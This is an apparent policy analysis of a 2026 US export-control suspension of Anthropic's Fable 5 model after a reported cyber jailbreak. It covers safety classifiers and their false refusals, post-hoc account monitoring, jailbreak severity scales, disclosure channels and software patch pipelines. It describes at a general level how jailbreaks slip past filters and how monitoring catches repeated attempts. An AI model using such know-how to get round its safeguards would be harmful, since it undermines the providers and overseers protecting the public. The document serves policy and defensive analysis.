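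The same arithmetic explains the fallback to Opus 4.8, because a provider that banned every flagged user would ban hundreds of honest people for each attacker. With the fallback, a defender with a simple problem may hardly notice the difference, and an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 will provide. That limit is useful protection as long as Opus 4.8 is clearly weaker at attacks. Opus 4.8 was weaker by more than half on the complete attacks in CyScenarioBench, but no weaker on the flaws that Amazon's researchers had used.

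Classifiers also miss some jailbreaks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a post in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of filters can withstand every possible prompt. Anthropic has reached the same view from experience. But the proof doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that gets through, and providers can increase that time.

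Providers differ greatly in how well their models resist jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two least secure and none for the two most secure. People who want to misuse a model can choose the least secure one, so one company's good filter protects the public only to the extent that rival models are less capable or equally well guarded.

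### Watching accounts after the answer

A classifier has to act within seconds, but human reviewers and slower software can look back over everything an account has done and compare it with other accounts. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, which provides the records for this review. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign, and the 832 accounts it banned over the following months, through monitoring of this general kind.

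Monitoring is best at catching people who keep trying. If a filter stops a technique 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, a person who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But a hundred flagged requests from one account are conspicuous, and a provider that notices the pattern after ten attempts can close the account while the chance of success is still below 10%. Filtering and monitoring are therefore more effective together than their separate success rates suggest.

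By the time a reviewer finds a problem, the user already has the answer. Anthropic's 30-day retention period is also much shorter than the median of 80 days that Garrity found between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation. An investigator who works backwards from a break-in may therefore find that Anthropic has deleted the relevant conversations, unless a reviewer had already set them aside.

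Keeping traffic longer would help investigators, but a security team's logs contain its code and descriptions of flaws it has not yet fixed, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into the provider. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has moved some checks closer to the moment of use. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the model now checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, and that the company has added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself.

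### Fable 5 after the suspension

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique "over 99%" of the time, while CyberScoop reported 99.9%. The two figures are compatible, but in 10,000 attempts a 99% filter would let through 100, compared with 10 for a 99.9% filter. Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases the model may provide information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

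Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic reported only CAISI's general praise, which is a judgement of the whole system rather than a measurement of one technique. CAISI's favourable view of the old safeguards also complicates the case for the order, because if they were already that strong, the new classifier closed only a small gap.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of blocked questions in basic biology and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic replied on X that some routine coding would go to Opus 4.8 and that it would try over the coming weeks to separate misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. The Resilient Cyber post describes asking Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks and being switched to Opus 4.8.

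Katie Moussouris, who had predicted this problem in June, made the most detailed complaint in a July post for Luta Security. She wrote that a question about bee flatulence had set off the filter for biological weapons, and asked how such sensitivity would affect security work. She also cited Anthropic's own research, in which the company had judged an earlier classifier impractical because it refused too many harmless queries and needed too much computing power.

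Moussouris's examples show that false alarms happen, but not how often. Anthropic has not said how far the new classifier raised the share of flagged sessions above the launch figure of under 5%. Without that number, readers cannot compare the classifier's drawbacks with its benefits. Moussouris would remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders, and would give defenders broad access quickly. Anthropic says it will do something similar once it can identify defenders.

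### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, Amodei and the officials had no agreed way to say how serious the Amazon technique was. Anthropic proposed one on 30 June and published a draft in July, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity and each step is several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores four things:

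- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn of the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level, which an assessor can raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a bypass that yields a simple database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

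A jailbreak's severity rating depends on what existing tools can already do, so the rating can fall even if the jailbreak doesn't change. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging program. A jailbreak that led a model to find this flaw in December 2021, before anything else could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

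The proposal, or something very like it, has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November the Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's version. The Forum scores the same four qualities from zero to three and uses the capability gain score as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

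A hypothetical case shows how the Forum's scores change. A consultant finds a prompt that gets a hosted model to write working exploits for one common type of database flaw, more reliably than any other public model. The prompt works on many programs, but only for that type of flaw, and it needs an expert's corrections. The consultant took a month to find it and reports it privately. Three weeks later, someone else posts it online. Two months after that, a developer releases an open-weight model that does the same thing without a jailbreak.

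| Quality (0 to 3) | Private report | After someone posts it | After the open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Result | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | Zero, because there is no gain |

Most disputes would be over the first row, which an assessor could reasonably rate a 1 or a 3. In the last column, the rating drops to zero even though owners of the vulnerable databases are in more danger than before, since anybody can now download the means of attack. This happens because the scale measures how urgently one provider should repair its filter. As with every comparison with existing models, its weakness is that five equally dangerous products could each receive a zero. The Forum says that a jailbreak rated zero is not necessarily harmless and that providers should handle it under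 their ordinary policies.

In the June case, the scale would have narrowed the argument to a single number. If Anthropic's comparison was right, the Amazon technique provided no capability gain and should have been rated CJS-0. Officials who disagreed would have had to name something that Fable 5 produced and other models could not. They might still have argued that a technique can do more than its discoverers demonstrated, and the draft lets an assessor raise a rating when the score seems to understate the risk.

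The Resilient Cyber post criticizes the scale on two grounds. First, the four scores do not account for what the model is connected to, though the same jailbreak does far more harm in a system that can change a company's live servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The post compares the scale to CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. US federal agencies had used CVSS to set repair deadlines until their cybersecurity agency replaced it with a method that takes account of actual exploitation. Second, AI companies would be grading failures of their own products. Moving the scale to the Forum does not solve this, because those companies founded the Forum. The writer would prefer that the scale be run by an organization such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards. He is a founding member of OWASP's competing project for scoring AI flaws, but the companies'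 conflict of interest would exist regardless of his own.

Outsiders need a way to report jailbreaks before anyone can score them. Anthropic opened a channel for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks on the reporting platform HackerOne. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the channel as unusually open because researchers sign no confidentiality agreement, can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other companies about the same technique. But Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, and the channel covers only cyber jailbreaks. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, according to the article. Amazon took its finding to the White House within two days of Fable 5's launch. Researchers with no working channel have more reason to go to officials or the press first.

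### Who is left outside

Moussouris predicts that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, and only about 200 had access in June. OpenAI says "thousands" of professionals take part in Daybreak, which is far more but still a small share of the world's defenders. The entry requirements also favour large organisations such as banks, which already have managed devices and single sign-on. A rural clinic with one technician may have neither.

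Small organisations benefit indirectly when a software maker with access repairs a product they use. Everybody who installed Firefox 150 received Mozilla's 271 repairs without applying for access. OpenAI also announced a programme called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders on 3 September, according to its *Security* news page, and has promised $1 billion to support those who protect infrastructure such as electricity and water. These measures do little for a clinic whose weak point is a badly configured server or a program that a former employee wrote. Such a clinic needs a capable model of its own, or somebody with access who will work on its behalf.

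Vetting also takes time, and refusals continue even inside the programmes. TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, reported that security researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI in effect replies that defenders should use the delay before strong offensive abilities become widely available, which its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window". But that is a reason to approve defenders faster. The researchers' complaint is most convincing for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because a refusal there holds up only the person who asked. For the hardest tasks, where those models still fail, a refusal also hinders attackers.

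Some critics would object to the arrangement even if it ran smoothly, because it lets two companies decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. OpenAI's criteria leave much to its judgement, and a company may prefer a famous customer to a deserving one. Government selection also has problems. Commerce chose which organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and all of them were American. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers and gives defenders certainty about access. Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company would address much of the objection without requiring officials to approve every hospital that wants access.

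The last objection is that people can steal, sell or lend credentials. Google has seen attackers buy anonymous access to premium models through intermediaries, and a Daybreak Red account would be worth much more to them than an ordinary one. A physical key stops someone who has only stolen a password, and a list of approved addresses stops that person from connecting from elsewhere. Neither measure stops an intruder who controls an approved employee's computer, or an employee who uses the account on someone else's behalf. In those cases, the provider can rely only on monitoring, and a penetration tester's normal requests look very similar to an attacker's. OpenAI could make misuse easier to detect by asking Red customers to register each client and the systems they have permission to test. Requests aimed at any other system would then stand out, whether an employee or an intruder sent them.

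## Reporting and repairing software flaws faster

Access tiers, filters and monitoring limit who can use a strong model, but once a hospital installs a fix for a flaw, attackers can't exploit it there, whether they have a stolen Daybreak account, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Some critics of the June order therefore thought officials had picked the wrong target. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, complained that the controls ignored "the larger problem of software safety". Three weeks before the order, Anthropic had similarly written that progress on security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can check, report and repair them.

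### One flaw from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library that other programs use to encrypt data, and billions of devices rely on it. By May 2026 Mythos Preview had found a flaw in it that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials by which a device recognises a genuine website. The model also built a working exploit, which an attacker could have used to run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

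A flaw like this goes through six stages before users are safe. The counts below are Anthropic's own and cover its search of open-source software up to 2 November.

| Stage | What AI speeds up | What people still do | Count or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching whole code bases | Choose what to search | 37,966 possible flaws |
| Confirmation | Writing test cases, spotting duplicates | Reproduce the flaw and judge its severity | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed |
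| Private report | Drafting and sorting reports | Read and answer them | 5,087 reported, 3,635 acknowledged |
| Repair | Proposing a fix | Design, check and release it | 629 repaired |
| Publication | Little | Agree on the timing | 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after an earlier repair |
| Installation | Little so far | Test the repair and install it | As little as 3 days allowed for urgent flaws in US federal agencies |

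To confirm a flaw, an expert reproduces it, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. Six outside security firms do most of this work for Anthropic, and they had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws. Their 94% confirmation rate makes the results look better than they are, because it includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code.

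The finder then reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. If nobody answers, a coordinating body can bring the two sides together. In Austria, a law in force since October gives this job to the national incident response team, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' law firm note *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026). Anthropic sent 63% of its reports without an independent check, sometimes because maintainers asked for them that way. In those cases, the maintainers also had to confirm the flaws.

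Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with many worthless AI-written reports. By November they had repaired about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. In May the company said serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 it had reported by then, so the average presumably leaves out the flaws that take longer to repair.

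When a flaw is published, it usually receives a number in the CVE catalogue, often assigned by the software's maker, so that defenders can all refer to the same flaw. The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194. According to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026), security leaders at a 2026 conference called the catalogue "weirdly fragile", and experts there warned about AI-driven threats, old infrastructure and disputes over funding.

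Anthropic also publishes a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but anyone can check the hash against the details once Anthropic releases them. This partly answers Schneier's complaint that the company was asking people to trust it, although a matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

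Data are poorest on whether users install the repairs. Anthropic stops counting when a maintainer releases a repair, and warns that users may not have installed it. Device makers that use wolfSSL must build the repaired version into their own products before users can install it. Ordinary companies also have more repairs to install. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft's monthly update covered 206 vulnerabilities in June, then a record, and 622 in July.

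### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Two common measurements of the time defenders have seem to contradict each other. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, so the average attack came a week before the repair. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By contrast, Garrity's median time from publication to evidence of exploitation is 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025.

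Both can be right, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull a mean below zero while barely changing a median. Garrity's data also include old flaws that attackers began using long after publication.

His breakdown is more useful for judging what faster repair could achieve. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws in his data on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025. Installing patches quickly would not have protected the first victims of those flaws, but defenders had at least some time to act on the other three-quarters.

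Early attacks also did not grow as fast as discoveries. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, similar to 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI discovery so far is "real but modest". However, his data end in June, and CyberScoop points out that the big AI searches began only in April and May.

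Repairing software flaws also doesn't stop intruders who don't need one. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 32% of intrusions began with an exploit. Others began with phone calls that tricked staff, or with access bought from an earlier intruder.

### The clearinghouse called Gold Eagle

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and volunteers from industry. The clearinghouse would coordinate who searches which software, confirm flaws, and prioritise and distribute repairs. The order mentions distributing patches but leaves the method to the agencies, so the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) overstates the gap when it objects that the order said nothing about how flaws found by AI would reach defenders.

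The suspension took up 18 of those 30 days. The administration launched the clearinghouse on 14 July as Gold Eagle, and an official told reporters that it would use closed models, including Mythos, to find flaws (CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). The government's order had taken Mythos away from defenders a month earlier.

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian government networks, helps run it. On 14 August CISA announced the software that receives reports, checks them and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, suitable reports then become cases in VINCE, an existing system for coordinated disclosure. Analysts at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center then take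 over the cases.

It is hard to say what Gold Eagle had achieved by December, because nobody appears to have published the number of flaws it has helped to repair. At the launch, the White House (2026) said it had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws. On 28 October Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, said it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Katie Moussouris had urged the government to record repair rates and times before Gold Eagle started, because otherwise "nobody will know if it helped" (Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*).

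In August, she was among the specialists who gave the clearinghouse a mixed verdict in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). She thought a service that checked reports, merged duplicates and sent repairs to everyone affected would be valuable. But she said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, and that researchers did not trust the Treasury as they had trusted that team for decades. She warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves, who could rob one database instead of a thousand companies.

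Alex Stamos saw no need for Gold Eagle and wanted the government to restaff CISA instead. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought checking reports was becoming less of a problem but valued the government's role in telling people which fixes to install. His company runs one of three private schemes that overlap with Gold Eagle, so he has an interest in keeping the federal role narrow.

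Participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary, which limits what it can coordinate. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reported in July that the main legal protections for companies that share security information were authorised only until 30 September. A company unsure of those protections has less reason to report a flaw in its own systems.

### Lewis's proposal to require AI tools

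Lewis wrote that the United States will need to "mandate the use of AI tools to improve software and network security". He compared software with cars and aeroplanes, which must meet safety requirements, and noted that a recent executive order on quantum computing had required action on encryption. He did not specify who would have to use the tools, on which software, or what would happen to those who refused.

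His proposal makes the most sense for unreleased software. If a developer finds a flaw before shipping, there is nobody to notify and users have no repair to install. Anthropic also expects these models' lasting benefit to come from catching flaws before release. The executive order offers network operators a voluntary version by telling the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools.

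Lewis says the objection that safety mandates would slow innovation has blocked them for decades. Nobody appears to have answered his proposal directly, but Moussouris's post on Gold Eagle raises a more serious objection. She writes that finding flaws "was never the bottleneck", so a law that makes companies search harder would mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. She would rather make commercial vendors liable for insecure products, fund the maintainers who do the repairs, and require companies that sell closed software to spend part of their profits on the open-source code they use.

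Gazlay, drawing on his experience at CISA, said that "most vulnerabilities don't need to get patched" and that agencies should concentrate on systems exposed to the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to use. Requiring agencies to act on everything an AI tool reports would take staff away from that work.

A duty to repair flaws quickly avoids some of these problems because it leaves the choice of tool open. CISA already imposes such a duty on federal agencies. Its directive BOD 26-04 sets deadlines as short as three days, depending on signs of exploitation, how exposed the system is, how easily an attacker could automate the attack and how much damage it would do. Moussouris objects that some of these criteria are subjective, and that a hospital and a bank may need to repair flaws in a different order. Still, an agency can meet a deadline with any competent model, whereas a law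 requiring a particular model could leave companies unable to comply after another suspension order.

### More known flaws, and repairs that help attackers

Better models find flaws faster than people fix them, which weakens the repair argument. Openwall quoted dashboard figures showing that 1,499 of Anthropic's reports were still open on 22 May. By 2 November, the number had risen to 4,458. Maintainers repaired about three flaws a day between those dates. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the list, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

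That calculation exaggerates the danger. Some of the reports are false alarms or concern flaws that can safely wait. The number of projects Anthropic was writing to also rose from 281 to 680, so the average number of open reports per project rose only from about five to between six and seven.

The flaws on a longer private list existed before they were found. An attacker might have found the wolfSSL flaw before Mythos Preview did. Garrity found 18 cases in Anthropic's ledger where somebody had repaired a flaw before the company reported it, so other people find the same flaws. An attacker with a similar model could also find them, which is a reason to report quickly.

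The list of flaws increases the risk if someone steals it, or if a flaw's publication deadline passes before it is repaired. By late July, Garrity had counted more than 150 findings that Anthropic had kept unpublished past their deadlines. Withholding them may have protected users of unrepaired software, but it also reduced the pressure on the makers to repair it.

Repairs can also help attackers. Anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed, and a model can turn that difference into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. In July 2025, at least two groups were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before a repair existed. Three more began exploiting it after Microsoft released one, Help Net Security reported.

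The fastest recent example involved PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites. On 20 October its maintainers announced an upcoming repair for two critical flaws, and they released it the next day. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company had seen thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours (ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*). The count later reached millions. These were attempts, not successful break-ins, and details had reportedly leaked beforehand, so the repair was not the attackers' only source of information.

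Attackers were already using the flaws, so withholding the repair would not have been safer. CISA added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to address them, but a three-day deadline was slow by then. It told organisations that could not update immediately to take their PHP systems offline. A clinic that books patients through such a system would have to close its booking page to follow that advice.

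Attackers may also break in before a repair is available. In an autumn campaign against Ivanti's remote-access equipment, attackers chained three flaws that had no repair at the time. Updating later fixed the flaws but did not remove intruders who had already used them. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that the attackers' activity evaded Ivanti's own integrity checker, so customers had to search for intruders even after updating.

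### Whether slow repair justifies a temporary restriction

Slow repair is a reason to keep AI exploit-writing away from the general public for a while. After a patch is released but before it is installed, a model that can quickly turn the patch into an attack on unpatched systems is more useful to criminals than to most defenders. This is the head-start argument applied to a single flaw. It supports filters such as Fable 5's, and vetted access for people who confirm and repair flaws, more directly than it supports a shutdown, which would also take the model away from those people.

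A shutdown would also have to last much longer than the eighteen-day one in June. The usual disclosure window is 90 days, five times as long. At their average pace, maintainers would clear only about 4% of the reports that were open in May in eighteen days, and losing the model does not give volunteers more time to write repairs.

A longer restriction could be worthwhile if governments and companies used the time to pay maintainers, hire analysts and get repairs installed, and if open-weight models did not catch up first. The June controls came with no such programme, and Gold Eagle, which might have used the time, opened two weeks after they ended.

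## Testing before release and legal powers to withdraw a model

A restriction long enough to help the people who write and install patches would need rules on who may impose it, on what evidence and for how long. The Commerce Department had few such rules to follow in June. Many critics of its order still accepted that a government might sometimes have to withdraw a model, and several described what would justify it.

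### Conditions for a justified withdrawal

The signatories of the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* did not all want AI regulation. If the administration was going to regulate models anyway, they asked it to meet four conditions:

- Base the rules on scientific evaluations, with input from industry and academia.
- Make them through a democratic process.
- Enforce them openly and fairly, and give companies appropriate time to fix problems.
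- Use them only as far as the safety of the American public requires.

The June order fell short of the first two. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA but published no evaluation, and Commerce sent its letter without public comment. Officials have a partial defence on the third if, as Sacks says, they asked Anthropic for a fix before they acted. But Anthropic took until 30 June to train a new classifier and satisfy the government that it worked, so in practice it could meet a demand for a fix that afternoon only by withdrawing the model.

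The fourth condition is harder to judge. The order seems broader than necessary, since it covered two models and the reported technique concerned only one. People who think a dangerous ability is reason enough to act will also consider more restriction necessary than people who first ask what rival models can do.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts". It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every developer. Anthropic benefits from a demanding standard for blocking models, but officials could also use the power it requested against its own products.

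Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, objected to making policy case by case. After the controls on Fable 5 ended, he wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports. He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. He added that the bureau behind the Fable 5 order was letting companies sell advanced chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Unpredictability can affect security because a developer who cannot tell what will trigger an order does not know which safeguards would avoid one.

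Four members of Congress, two from each party, tried to find out what had prompted the order. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked twelve questions, including whether other models had the same ability, whether the Commerce Department had tested them all against one standard, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hear them in a classified session. That offer weakens one defence of the order's secrecy, since officials can explain classified evidence to Congress without publishing it.

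### When there is no time for procedure

The usual reply is that an urgent threat may not leave time for any of this. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, in which officials "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". Loveless finds the government's case persuasive but asks how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall, who decides, and what chance the company gets to respond.

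The reply is convincing for some emergencies. If criminals were already sharing a universal jailbreak, a public consultation would take too long to help. But most of the procedure can take place before or after the emergency. Congress can set the threshold for an order in advance, officials can issue one within hours, and the order can lapse unless they justify it soon afterwards.

A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar limit, Commerce would have had to defend its evidence by 26 June or let the controls end. Anthropic would still have lost its customers for two weeks, so a time limit reduces but does not eliminate the harm of a mistaken order.

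### The voluntary review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June sought to address disputes over a model's risks before it goes on sale. According to Mondaq, developers voluntarily submit models, and officials test their cyber abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

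That last point had been in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory and that a later one gave officials 90 days.

The agencies finished the detailed framework in early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and excludes open-weight models. It doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials asked companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

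Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable because a developer could train a model to do badly on tasks it has seen, and the tasks may reveal what American agencies know about attacking networks. These reasons do not justify hiding the threshold or the criteria for choosing partners. Fortune (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry know neither. A small laboratory therefore can't tell whether its next model will qualify, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally.

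Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Harris and Cho report that a federal judge struck down one of the Defense Department's measures against the company in August, on constitutional and procedural grounds, and that an appeals court upheld another in September. Neither ruling concerned the export controls, but a company in that position has reason to doubt that a secret test will be neutral.

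### What happened to CAISI

CAISI had been the government's main tester of unreleased models and a source of public information about them. Within about a week of the executive order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that CAISI's internal work continued. Its joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out after that.

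In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the unit's senior officials would move to the White House, partly because the White House had found it hard to coordinate with Commerce. By November the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by La Nación, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

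Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might alter or mute the unit's findings to please the industry. Others thought that working near the president could bring the unit more money and attention. Either group could be right, but the loss of public reports matters for any future suspension. In June, Anthropic and the officials disagreed about what other models could do, and both might have accepted a published CAISI comparison as evidence.

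### How the review has worked so far

OpenAI announced a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, before the framework existed. The preview was something like a first trial of the review, since OpenAI had shown the models to the government and told it which partners would get them first. According to Mayer Brown, the company called this a "short-term step". General release followed in July.

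The finished framework's performance is much harder to assess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published it as of 10 September. There also appears to be no public count of the models that officials have reviewed, delayed or asked a company to change. Without such information, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework has prevented a disaster or approved every model.

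The administration has since added a one-page accord, which six technology firms signed on 29 September, agreeing to adopt internal controls and audits. Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord is voluntary and gives nobody the power to withdraw a model.

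A more useful change may come from Trump's new AI task force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. In June, the White House learned of a bypass from a chief executive. A regular reporting channel would give officials earlier warning and a record of similar cases for comparison.

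### Whether a review would have caught the June problem

Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers nevertheless had a bypass within two days of release.

The number of people trying to bypass a model's safeguards rises steeply at launch, so users may find a bypass that testers missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain bypass takes an average of 5,000 hours of effort to find. If discoveries occur at random, 2,000 hours of testing before release have a 33% chance of finding it. After release, 10,000 users who each try for an hour have an 86% chance. A longer review improves the odds, but no small group of testers can match the public for variety.

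The classified benchmarks planned under the executive order measure a model's cyber abilities, but the June dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards. The model's abilities were not in doubt, since Anthropic had described them itself. A review could examine the safeguards only if the developer submitted them with the model, which is one reason to ask for a near-final version. On 30 June Anthropic promised to give officials early access to both models and safeguards when a model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign technical staff to work with those officials.

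Releasing the model to trusted partners first might have worked better than the government's own 30 days. Amazon was a partner in Project Glasswing, but partners received Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards, so they had no such safeguards to bypass. If Anthropic had first given Fable 5 to a few dozen such companies for two weeks, Amazon might have found its bypass technique before any customer depended on the model.

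A tester who finds a bypass must also persuade someone that it matters. Before the launch, UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which was potentially much more serious than Amazon's finding, but the launch went ahead. CAISI's researchers later praised even the original safeguards. A reviewer who saw Fable 5 list some known flaws in a piece of code might well have called the result minor, as Anthropic did. An earlier test would have helped most if both sides had already agreed how to score the result, because they could then have argued about it before the model's release.

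### The powers compared

The June letter relied on export-control law that Congress had not written with hosted models in mind, and officials who use that law need not publish their evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. Challengers must therefore rely on narrower arguments, such as the claim in the one customer lawsuit that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown suggests a less arbitrary use of the same law, in which officials would decide which technical features worry them and the Bureau of Industry and Security could then publish a control that applies to every model with those features.

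Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Before making a request, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts if it wishes, and hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers fixes during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

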